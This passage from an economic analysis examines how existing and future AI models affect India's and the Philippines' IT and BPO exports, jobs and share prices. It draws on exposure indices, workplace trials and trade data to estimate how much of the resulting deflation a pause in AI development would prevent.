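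India's IT industry employs nearly 6 million of the country's roughly 600 million workers, or about 1%. Suppose their work has an exposure score of 0.6 and everyone else's averages 0.2. India's national score is then 0.204, barely higher than the 0.2 it would be without the industry. If the industry earns 40% of the country's export income and other exports score 0.2, the score weighted by export income is 0.36.

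The estimate of 12.7 million exposed workers in the Philippines covers the whole workforce. It is easy to mistake for an estimate about outsourcing, partly because reports such as the one on MyJoyOnline give it alongside the size of that industry. If 12.7 million is 27.2% of the workforce, the country has about 46.7 million workers, and the outsourcing industry's 1.9 million are about 4% of them. Even if AI could do part of every outsourcing job, about 85% of the exposed workers would be employed elsewhere, such as in shops, banks and government offices.

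About 1.7 million Filipinos are in the ILO's highest category, which is coincidentally the same as the number who work in contact centres and business process management. The two groups are different because the ILO sorts people by occupation, so it counts billing clerks who work for hospitals as well as those who work for exporters.

A country's exposure also depends on the kind of work it exports. The ILO puts software developers and application programmers in its second-highest exposure category, while the highest includes many clerical jobs. By this measure, the back-office work that the Philippines exports is more exposed than India's programming work. Yet the ILO finds that technology workers use AI most and that its use remains limited in many clerical jobs. Programmers may therefore be affected first despite their lower score.

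The effect on exported work also depends on how quickly companies, mostly foreign ones, adopt AI. In a World Bank survey, 24% of American firms used AI agents or automated whole processes with AI, compared with an average of 10% across six developing countries. The World Bank argues that slower adoption has limited job losses in poorer countries. Slower local adoption protects a clerk at a Philippine bank much better than a clerk in Manila who works for an American bank, since the American bank can automate the work and end the contract.

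Murugan and colleagues find a similar dependence on remittances, the money migrants send home. Tajikistan's own workforce has below-average exposure, but remittances from Russia equal 37% of its GDP and Russia is highly exposed. Counting that income puts Tajikistan above the average. The Philippines depends on both remittances and BPO, which are about the same size.

### Which smaller economies belong in the comparison

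A country's balance of payments, the record of its transactions with the rest of the world, shows how much it earns from this trade. Software exports appear under computer services, while accounting, consulting and most back-office work appear under other business services. Dividing the total of these exports by GDP gives a rough measure of how much the country depends on them. This measure can mislead in a country such as Ireland, where multinationals book large software sales that support relatively few local jobs.

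ING estimates that the two kinds of export together make up 8.5% of India's GDP. The closest figure for the Philippines is an IMF estimate, reported by BusinessWorld, that BPO accounted for 7.4% of GDP in 2023. The two countries therefore seem to depend on the trade to a similar degree, though the figures measure slightly different things. But the Philippine industry employs about 4% of the country's workers and India's IT industry about 1%, so losing a tenth of the jobs in each country would affect about four times as large a share of workers in the Philippines.

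Among smaller economies, the World Bank names Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as regional hubs for service exports where job losses from AI could have substantial consequences. Unemployment in the region is concentrated among educated young people, whom outsourcing firms tend to hire. Youth unemployment exceeds 25–30% in some countries.

Egypt sells software and customer support in Arabic, English and several other European languages. Remittances and tourism are also major sources of its foreign income, so it probably depends less on outsourcing than the Philippines. The World Bank expects AI to augment many of the jobs linked to Egypt's exports, but this covers all exports and may not apply to call centres.

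Language could affect how quickly AI replaces call-centre work. According to the World Bank, a few languages dominate the data used to train AI models. AI may therefore find it harder to serve callers who speak Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic than those who speak English or French. If only future models can handle those dialects well, a pause would protect Arabic-language support for longer. Morocco's call centres, however, mainly serve customers in France.

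The work Jamaica sells is closer to that of the Philippines, since its call centres serve North American customers in English. Murugan and colleagues give Jamaican women an exposure score of 0.32, compared with 0.23 for Jamaican men and 0.30 for Filipino women.

These four countries belong with India and the Philippines because they sell similar work. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco probably earn a smaller share of GDP from this work, so a pause would matter less to their national income, though it could still matter a good deal to young graduates.

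### Whether the scores fit exported work

Most indices take their task descriptions from O*NET, an American database. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, points out that occupations differ between rich and poor countries. Surveys of workers' skills are an alternative, but the main ones cover only 53 countries, and some date from the early 2010s.

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) finds that standard indices systematically overestimate the effect of generative AI in developing countries. Even in occupations rated highly exposed, workers there do much less non-routine analysis, the kind of task generative AI mainly targets. An accounts clerk in a small Indian town, for example, may spend much of her day stamping forms and dealing with visitors, which an index based on American offices would not reflect.

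This correction probably applies much less to exporters. An agent in Manila who answers calls for an American bank does roughly what an agent in Ohio would do, with the same software and rules, so an American task list may describe her job more accurately than a Philippine one. She also has the computer and internet connection that many workers in poorer countries lack. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that unequal access to digital technology could bring the disruption to developing countries before the productivity gains. Export offices already have that access, so the disruption could reach them early.

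### Present models and future ones

An exposure score does not show when AI might do the work. The Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026) reports the ILO's warning that exposure shows where AI is technically able to do tasks and does not predict whether jobs will disappear. Data on actual use are not an adequate substitute for these scores. *Who Counts as Exposed?* notes that people may rarely use Anthropic's Claude for a task that they do with another company's AI product. For instance, an insurer's automated claims system would not appear in Claude's usage figures.

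The indices do not separate what existing models can do from what only better ones could do, which is their biggest gap for judging the effects of a pause. An influential 2024 index by Eloundou and colleagues counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A task that would still take a person half as long as before therefore gets the same score as one that AI could do alone.

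Suppose a call centre has 1,000 agents, the number of calls stays the same, and AI could help with tasks that take up 60% of working time. If existing models halve the time those tasks take, the centre needs 700 agents. If future models eliminate the tasks, it needs 400. A pause would then delay 300 of the 600 eventual job losses, because those 300 depend on models that do not exist yet. The exposure score would be the same if existing models could already eliminate the tasks.

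The World Bank models future progress mainly by adding occupations to the exposed group. With moderate progress, exposed jobs reach 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. The share exceeds 50% if AI can also do routine manual work in factories and on farms. Call-centre and software jobs are already in the exposed group, so neither scenario shows how many more of their tasks future models would take over.

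## What trials show existing AI can already do

Workplace trials and benchmarks test particular models at a known date, so they can show what existing AI can do, which an exposure score cannot. If released models save labour in these trials, a pause cannot prevent the AI deflation that such savings cause.

Most trials measure how much more a worker produces in an hour, but a client cares about how many hours it has to pay for. If output per hour rises by 15%, the same work takes 1/1.15 of the time, or about 13% less.

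### Assistants for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on exported support work. The study covers 5,172 agents who gave technical help by chat for a large American software company. Some worked for the company and others for outsourcing firms. About 89% were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and they served American small businesses. An AI assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

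The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who did not, adjusting for each agent's earlier performance and experience. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, a gain of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. Chats became about 9% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed.

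Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. After two months in the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. A supplier could therefore rely more on lower-paid beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, so they could not tell whether this happened.

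The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, so a pause today would not reverse the 13% saving in labour. Even a limit on deployment might not reverse it completely. When the software temporarily failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they received it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

A newer trial found a similar gain in speed but a more mixed effect on quality. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of Alibaba's support agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Agents with the assistant worked faster and received better ratings, but their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, ratings fell and more customers came back. These agents were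 handling several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have disrupted how they divided their attention.

### AI that answers customers alone

Both assistants left a person in charge of the conversation. The larger threat to the Philippines is AI that handles the whole conversation, and the public evidence on this is much weaker. Daily Tribune's *BPO employees to halt work if AI threats not resolved* reports that unnamed "stakeholders" fear AI agents could resolve up to 80% of routine customer queries by themselves, but it cites no trial or company result.

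Even if the figure were right, call centres could not necessarily cut 80% of their staff, because routine queries are usually short and difficult ones take up more of an agent's day. The bank agent in the earlier example spends 20% of her time on routine questions. If AI resolved four-fifths of them, it would save 16% of her time, plus some of the time she spends finding records and writing up calls.

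Many companies already filter out easy queries before a person sees them. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, a chatbot looks up the customer's order and offers solutions from a fixed list. Ni and colleagues explain that customers can move to a human agent if this fails. The agents in their trial therefore handled problems that older automation had not solved. A newer model could probably resolve some of these too, but the trial did not test that.

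Mistakes also matter more when nobody checks the reply. The GPT-3 assistant showed its suggestions only to the agent, who could reject wrong ones, and it made none on topics where it had too little data. A company that wants AI to work alone has to decide what should happen when the AI is wrong or has too little data. The company also needs a good measure of success. If it counts a chat as resolved when the customer stops typing, it will include customers who gave up. Alibaba used a stricter measure, whether the customer returned with the same problem.

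It is unclear how much of the remaining call-centre work would require future models to automate, and so how many of these jobs a pause would protect.

### Writing code and finishing software

In early 2025, a trial by METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well, although they believed they were faster. Dubach writes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the current effect. Other researchers have since found large gains, but the gains are smaller when measured in finished software instead of code.

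He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before joining the main program. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the level of early 2025.

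This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because other things at the company changed too. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares changes in each developer's output with those of colleagues in the same months, is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods give average gains of about 14–18%, one of them not statistically significant, but they probably understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more. Conditions for AI were also unusually good at this company, which paid for as much use as its developers wanted.

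Indian IT firms do a great deal of maintenance on old systems, where current AI may help less. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, while the gain in older ones was 12% and not statistically significant. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. If the difference holds elsewhere, current AI threatens new development more than maintenance, and a pause could protect maintenance work that only better models would make much cheaper.

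Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding AI agents that edit code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install).

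The table converts the main results into savings on the same amount of output.

| Measure | Gain in output per worker | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Support problems resolved, with a GPT-3 assistant | 15% | 13% |
| Pull requests at one company, preferred estimate | 46% | 32% |
| Pull requests in the same company's older code | 12%, not statistically significant | 11% |
| Software releases on GitHub | 30% | 23% |

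These savings are large enough to explain much of the discount clients now demand. Nomura's figures imply that AI has added roughly 10–15 percentage points to discounts at contract renewal. All the results except the GPT-3 one come from tools that companies were using in 2025 or 2026. The comparison is rough, though, because a pull request can be large or trivial, and the GitHub data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which is what Indian firms mainly work on.

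### Whether better models would save much more labour

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when to publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. Suppose finished software depends equally on the two:

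output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−⅓)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, but the equal weights are an assumption. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying code by 2.8, the factor by which GitHub commits rose, raises output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

In this example, a future model that only wrote code faster would save clients almost no more money, so a pause that delayed it would protect hardly any export income. A model that could be trusted to review code or choose what to build would save far more, because it would take over work that people still do. Demirer and colleagues expect the next gains to depend on whether AI can write code that needs less checking or take over later stages, and on how widely the tools spread.

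Companies have already begun to use AI to review code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly. That measure would miss problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody on the staff understands.

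The two studies disagree somewhat about how much new models matter. The gains on GitHub follow the dates of major model launches. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of three new Claude models from the effect of practice. When they tested a made-up launch in August 2025, a month without a new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. If practice explained most of the gain, programmers would keep getting faster during a pause.

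### Moving old code to a new language

Code migration, rewriting a working program in another programming language, is a staple of outsourcing. It takes many hours, and the client usually wants the new program to do exactly what the old one did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Moving its 535,496 lines of code took 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

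Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust. He then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two other copies checked every piece of new code without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Bun's existing tests then showed whether the new program behaved like the old one. When the copies kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

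This is his own account, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used. Some of it is visible from outside the company. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since 17 June.

Willison puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Five engineers working 2,000 hours each at $30 an hour, the rate in the earlier staffing example, would cost the client $300,000. AI would then save a little under half the money, before counting Sumner's time, and nearly all of the waiting. The time saved matters too, because a company often has to stop improving a program while rewriting it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years.

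The model was an early version of Claude Fable 5, which is already on sale, so a pause would come too late to prevent migrations like this one. But Bun was a favourable case because Sumner knew the program thoroughly and its tests made about a million checks. An old insurance system may have few tests and depend on rules that nobody wrote down. A supplier would have to find out what the system is meant to do before it could check an AI's translation, and people would still have to do much of that work.

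### Complete freelance projects

The trials of assistants cannot show whether AI could do a whole job without the supplier. The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closer to testing this. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built the benchmark from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including data analysis, web applications, architectural drawings and video. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

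When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. The new results date from July, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. The leaderboard has no scores for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the best released model may already do better.

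Some of the improvement did not require a better model. For the latest tests, the researchers gave the models better software to work with, larger budgets and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it improved. People could keep making such changes during a pause. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the new setup, and Fable 5 succeeded about twice as often. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, partly because it costs more to run, but the gap in success rates is still good evidence that new models matter a lot for complete projects.

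A client would also have to pay for the failures. The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had cost that much, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the average freelancer's charge of $633. The true figure is lower because many attempts stayed under the limit, and a client could reduce it further by using AI only for the kinds of project it does well. Someone also has to check the work. When the researchers had an AI do this, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

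Most of the threat to complete projects therefore seems to depend on models or tools that do not exist yet. If outsourcing contracts resembled these projects, s would be much higher for replacing a supplier than for reducing its hours. But the resemblance is limited, because video and architecture are a small part of what India sells, and the benchmark excludes work that needs direct contact with the client, such as customer support. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do whole professions. An outsourcing firm often has to find out what the client wants and adjust the work when the client changes its mind.

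### Why companies adopt AI late

Companies take years to make full use of a released model. The support company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study had a limited budget for its assistant and relied on two trainers, who also had other work. At the company that aimed to double output, developers could use the tools freely, but average output did not double until the tenth month. The estimated gain grew from 1.51 times after three months of use to 1.99 times after nine. He and colleagues compare this with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once companies had reorganised work and trained staff.

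Cost is another reason for delay, especially where wages are low. Spending on Claude Code at that company rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. The junior in the earlier staffing example costs her employer $10 an hour, or about $1,600 a month, so an $856 tool would raise her monthly cost by more than half. An American company that pays an engineer several times as much could justify the same tool with a much smaller gain in output.

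Multi-year contracts add to the delay. Because of these delays, clients have not yet received all the savings that existing AI makes possible. Deflation can continue until they do, even if no new model appears.

Suppose better models add 5 percentage points a year to the labour that AI could save, and clients obtain a fifth of the available savings each year. If 20 points of savings are left over from earlier years, clients obtain 5 of the 25 points available, which leaves 20 again. Deflation therefore stays at 5 points a year. If a pause stops the new savings, clients still obtain a fifth of what remains each year.

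| Year of the pause | Deflation without a pause (points) | Deflation with a pause (points) | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 49% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 67% |

The last column, s, is the share of deflation that needs future models. It grows with the length of the pause and averages 28% over a two-year pause. If clients obtained only a tenth of the available savings each year, the backlog would be larger and a two-year pause would prevent only about 15% of the deflation. A short pause therefore protects exporters least when their clients are slow to adopt AI, because those clients still have many savings left to obtain from existing models.

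With the values in the earlier worked example, if s is 28%, a pause would raise India's export income as long as u, the share of new AI work that needs future models, is below 80%. The backlog makes that condition easier to meet, because clients who have not yet used existing AI to cut their bills have usually not finished installing it, and suppliers can sell them the installation work during a pause.

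## Exports, hiring and share prices so far

Export and job totals show little sign of harm from existing AI, although some should have reached exporters by now because clients have begun to collect the savings it makes possible. India's software exports rose by 8.2% in the year to March 2026, and Philippine contact centres added more than 60,000 jobs in 2025. Indian hiring and share prices do show signs of trouble, but both could have other causes.

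### India's export earnings

The Reserve Bank of India surveys software exporters every year. It contacted 7,569 companies for the latest survey, and the 2,363 that replied account for about 89% of estimated exports. The table uses figures from Mint to compare the year to March 2026 (FY26) with the year before.

| Exports | FY25 ($ billion) | FY26 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 131.3 | 147.0 | +12.0% |
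| BPO | 55.8 | 56.0 | +0.4% |
| Engineering services | 10.8 | 12.0 | +11.1% |
| Software products | 6.8 | 6.4 | −5.9% |
| Total | 204.7 | 221.4 | +8.2% |

IT services accounted for $15.7 billion of the $16.7 billion increase, although this is the work that AI coding tools make cheaper. Total exports also grew slightly faster than in FY25, when they rose by 7.3% (Business Standard, *Exports of software services by Indian companies gain 7.3%*, 2025).

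India's BPO exports barely grew, and after inflation they probably shrank. That fits the fear that AI will replace routine office work first. But finance, accounting and tax work dominates these exports, according to IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026), so the slow growth is weak evidence about call centres.

More recent figures cover all services, including transport and travel. On 30 October the Reserve Bank put India's services exports for September 2026 at $39.3 billion, 7.2% more than a year earlier, according to Webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026). Financial Express had earlier reported a first estimate of $36.35 billion, a fall of 0.87%. The revision raised export growth for April to September from 8.69% to about 10.2%.

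Growth was still slower in September than in August, when it was 13.7%, but much of the difference arose because exports had grown faster in September a year earlier. They rose by 12.7% in September 2025 and by only 2.9% in August 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Monthly data on India's international trade in services*. Over two years, exports rose by about 21% for September and 17% for August.

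*India’s exports of goods and services surge 30 pc* (IANS, 2026) gives a first estimate for October of $40.5 billion, about 15% more than a year earlier. September's estimate was wrong by nearly $3 billion, so October's could change a good deal too. Exports for April to October reached $259.8 billion, up from $234.2 billion a year earlier, according to *India’s Merchandise Exports Surge 21.96% In April–October; October Shipments Jump 45%* (Shukla, 2026).

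Exports of computer services and other business services both rose in July to September, according to Asianet Newsable's *India Forex Reserves Grow by 46.7 Billion in First Half of 2026* (2026), so the growth did not come only from transport and travel. India's imports of services grew faster than its exports, so its net earnings from services rose by only about 6% that quarter, to $53.9 billion, while gross exports rose by about 11%. Payments to foreign AI companies count as imports, but these totals do not show how large those payments were.

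ING economist Deepali Bhargava thinks fears of AI disruption "look premature in India and the Philippines," according to Business Standard. India's exports of digitally delivered services have grown by 45% since 2022, compared with 32% worldwide, so its share of the world market has risen by about a tenth. This is good evidence that India has not lost ground to other suppliers, but weaker evidence about AI's effect, because AI could have slowed the whole market's growth while India's share rose.

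### Hiring at Indian firms

Net additions, the number of people who join an industry minus the number who leave, fell from 445,000 in FY22 to 135,000 in FY26, according to figures Singh cites from Nasscom, the Indian industry association. Annual hiring of new graduates fell from a post-pandemic peak of about 380,000 to about 180,000.

The industry was still growing in FY26. Its workforce grew by 135,000 people, or about 2.3%, while software exports rose by 8.2%, so exports per worker rose by nearly 6%. AI could explain this, but so could higher prices or a shift towards better-paid work.

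The figures do not clearly show that the fall in hiring is concentrated among graduates, as it should be if AI were mainly replacing juniors. Firms hired about 200,000 fewer graduates than at the peak, but net additions fell by 310,000. The other 110,000 must come from hiring fewer experienced people or from more people leaving. The comparison is rough because graduate hiring may not have peaked in FY22.

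Graduate hiring at TCS, India's largest IT firm, has fallen in two stages. The company took on more than 100,000 graduates in FY22, then about 40,000–44,000 a year. For FY27 it had made about 25,000 offers, according to UnearthInsight. The first drop followed an unusual boom in demand for digital projects, so it is poor evidence of AI's effect on hiring. The second came as AI coding agents spread through the industry, which makes AI a more likely cause.

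TCS also cut about 12,200 jobs in 2025, or roughly 2% of its staff. Huxiu's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites ING's figure that India's top IT firms together gained only 17 employees in the first nine months of FY26. *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Nasscom for a net loss of 1,427 jobs in the third quarter of FY26. Lan applies this figure to the whole sector, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 135,000 jobs over the year, so the figure may cover only the largest firms.

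Wipro offers more direct evidence of a link to AI. In September, according to Huxiu, the company said its internal use of AI had freed capacity equal to 20,000 employees, many of whom it retrained and gave other work. Wipro produced this figure itself, and companies have reasons to exaggerate how well they use AI. If the figure is roughly right, existing models have already saved a lot of labour at one large exporter without an equal number of layoffs. A firm in that position can take on new projects without hiring, which hurts the graduates it would otherwise have recruited.

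### Work moving to global capability centres

Some of the work that large IT firms have lost has stayed in India, because clients can move it from a supplier to their own global capability centres (GCCs) there.

Suppose an American bank pays TCS $100 million a year for the work of 2,000 engineers, then opens its own office in Hyderabad and moves the work there. TCS loses $100 million in annual revenue and no longer needs those 2,000 people for the contract. But the bank needs about 2,000 engineers in Hyderabad, and the money it sends to pay for them still counts as an Indian export. The export total may dip slightly, because an office the bank owns does not need to charge it a supplier's full profit margin.

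India had an estimated 2,117 such centres in FY26, according to Huxiu, with 2.36 million employees and revenue of about $100 billion. If the industry's total of nearly 6 million workers includes those employees, they make up about two-fifths of it. Hiring figures for TCS or Infosys therefore leave out a large part of the labour market.

The Reserve Bank's survey does not list GCCs separately, but its figures for private limited companies probably include many of them. Those companies' exports grew by 11.6% in FY25, compared with 1.3% for public limited companies such as TCS and Infosys. In FY26 private companies' exports grew by 9.3%, compared with 6.4% for all other exporters. These figures are consistent with work moving to GCCs but do not prove it, because private companies also include Indian subsidiaries of foreign outsourcing groups.

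Smaller firms are also growing faster than their large rivals. According to Huxiu, TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by about 1–3% between April and June 2026, while Persistent grew by 16% and Coforge by about a third. Acquisitions may explain some of Coforge's growth. These companies also sell AI-assisted work, so competition among Indian suppliers may explain part of what looks like damage from AI.

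But GCCs are not safe from automation. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, reports that multinationals are trying to get more from their existing teams in India instead of expanding them as fast as before, according to Financial Express. A bank that owns its Hyderabad office keeps all the savings from AI there, so it has at least as much reason to use AI as an outside supplier does.

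### The Philippines and its two scenarios for 2028

Philippine contact centres and business process management firms employed 1.62 million people in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, a rise of about 4%. These figures come from the sector's trade association, which expects about 1.73 million in 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). The growth suggests that clients are sending new work to the country faster than existing AI is replacing agents.

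The wider industry association, IBPAP, is less certain about the next few years and has published a faster and a slower scenario for 2028 (Daily Tribune, 2026). The revenue per job in the table is calculated from the other two rows.

| | 2025 | 2028, slower | 2028, faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Jobs | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
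| Revenue per job | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

In the slower scenario, the industry earns $3 billion more than in 2025 with 40,000 fewer people. If each worker brought in as much revenue as in 2025, $43.3 billion would support about 2.03 million jobs, 180,000 more than IBPAP expects.

Workers as a group may not share equally in a rise in revenue. If average pay rose by 2% a year in the slower scenario, total wages would be about 4% higher in 2028, while revenue would be more than 7% higher. The rest of the extra revenue would go to other costs, such as AI software, or to the owners, many of whom are foreign. Workers who kept their jobs would earn more, but there would be fewer openings for new workers.

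Revenue per job is almost the same in both scenarios, rising by a little over 3% a year. The gap of 290,000 jobs therefore comes almost entirely from how much work clients send. Employment grows only if revenue grows by more than about 3% a year. Revenue grows by 2.4% a year in the slower scenario and 7.8% in the faster one.

The rise in revenue per job could have causes other than AI. If wages and prices rose by 3% a year, the numbers would look much the same. IBPAP also expects growth in better-paid work such as healthcare information and banking services, which would raise revenue per job even if no task were automated.

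The slower scenario could also involve a sharper reversal than it first appears, with about 90,000 jobs lost between 2026 and 2028. If contact centres reach 1.73 million jobs in 2026 and the rest of the industry stays the same size, total employment will be about 1.94 million that year, before falling to 1.85 million by 2028. These projections come from an association that promotes the industry, so employment could fall further than the slower scenario projects.

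### Share prices and the call to slow AI

By mid-September 2026, the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten large Indian IT companies, had fallen 21% since the start of the year. Infosys shares fell 43% from their February high to their July low, based on prices in Mint's *IT behemoth Infosys shares surge 6%* (2026).

On Tuesday 15 September, the first day of trading in Mumbai after Amodei's first essay, Nifty IT rose by as much as 5.06%, according to Goel. By late that morning, the gain had narrowed to 4.02%, according to Business Standard's *Indian IT stocks rally as AI caution eases disruption fears* (2026).

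The timing suggests that the call for slower progress was a cause, and other share prices make this more likely. Business Standard's *Stock Market LIVE* (2026) reported Nifty IT up 5% when the Nifty 50, an index of India's largest companies, was up only 0.44%, so a general rise in Indian shares cannot explain the jump. Mint reports that shares in companies that profit from building AI fell on Monday. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.4% and the technology investor SoftBank lost 10.7%. American-traded shares in Infosys rose by 6%, and Accenture and Cognizant were among the companies that gained 5–8%. This is roughly what would happen if investors thought slower AI progress would help outsourcing firms and hurt AI suppliers.

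A foreign broker had described India as an "anti-AI" market, meaning one that might hold its value if AI shares fell. Some investors who sold Nvidia that week may have bought Infosys for that reason, with little regard to how much Indian firms would earn.

Even if the essay caused the whole rise, share prices alone don't show how much investors thought a slowdown was worth, because that depends on how much more likely they thought the essay had made one. Nifty IT rose by about 4.6 percentage points more than the Nifty 50. That would imply a slowdown was worth 46% of the companies' value if investors thought the essay had made it 10 percentage points more likely, but only about 9% if they thought it had become 50 points more likely.

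The rise on the prospect of slower AI was also not unusually large. Nifty IT fell by more than 3% during the day on 9 September, according to Business Today's *Infosys, TCS, HCL Tech, Coforge, Tech Mahindra, Wipro* (2026), so at its highest on 15 September the index was less than 2% above its level before that fall. It rose by as much on 13 October, gaining 5.22% after technology companies reported better earnings than investors expected, according to India TV's *Stock surges 1,100 points, Nifty tops 22,700 amid firm buying*.

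The rally did not last long. Two days later, IT shares fell the most in a rising market, with HCLTech and TCS each down about 1%. Business Today's *TCS, Infosys, Tech Mahindra, HCL Tech* (2026) links the fall to higher American interest rates. Ajit Mishra of Religare Broking had told Goel that he expected the essay's effect to be brief, partly because companies had already invested so much in AI.

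Share prices also do not measure the export income that a country wants to protect. They reflect expected profits, which can rise when a firm cuts its wage bill. The Nifty IT index excludes the GCCs and the foreign groups that run Philippine call centres. A pause could therefore raise the index without saving many jobs, or protect jobs at companies outside it.

### Crisil's outlook

The rating agency Crisil expects revenue growth in IT services to stay weak in FY27 and FY28, according to IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). Crisil sees clients renegotiating deals and reconsidering their technology spending as they adopt AI. It expects medium-sized firms to grow by a high single-digit percentage, faster than the sector as a whole.

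Yet Crisil also expects the companies' operating margins to be 22–23% this year and their credit profiles to remain stable. A credit profile reflects how likely a company is to repay its debts. Indian IT firms have little debt and plenty of cash, so their credit profiles could stay stable for years even if they grew slowly and hired almost nobody.

Crisil thinks the profit margin could narrow from next year as the benefit of a weaker rupee fades and spending on AI continues. UnearthInsight expects AI and the discounts that come with it to take two to three percentage points off large firms' margins by FY30.

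### Demand, currencies, interest rates and visas

Apart from AI, the most obvious explanation for slow hiring is weak client spending. Crisil describes a four-year slowdown, so it began before AI coding agents could replace much labour. The Global Trade Research Initiative blames inflation and high interest rates in Western economies, which led companies to postpone new technology projects. Comparing FY26 with FY22 also makes the fall in hiring look worse than a comparison with a normal year would, because companies were spending heavily on digital projects in FY22, after the pandemic.

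AI may have caused some of the weak spending even without automating any work. Kotak found that most of the recent growth in technology spending has gone to chips and AI, which leaves less for Indian suppliers. A pause might free some of that money if clients stopped waiting for better models, but they would still have to pay for the AI they already use.

A falling rupee can make Indian firms look healthier than they are. If it falls from 90 to 95.4 per dollar, a firm with unchanged dollar revenue reports 6% more in rupees. The Reserve Bank's export figures avoid this problem because they are in dollars.

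A weaker rupee can also look like AI deflation. If 60% of a supplier's costs are in rupees, a 6% rise in the number of rupees per dollar cuts its total costs in dollars by about 3.4%. The supplier could then offer clients a discount nearly that large and keep its margin, even if its engineers worked no faster. That discount would be about as large as the yearly loss Kotak expects from AI, so some of the discounts that analysts attribute to AI could be due to the exchange rate. The effect may now be reversing, because the rupee has strengthened since the second week of October, according to *Indian economy stood out amid uneven global growth, says RBI November bulletin* (2026).

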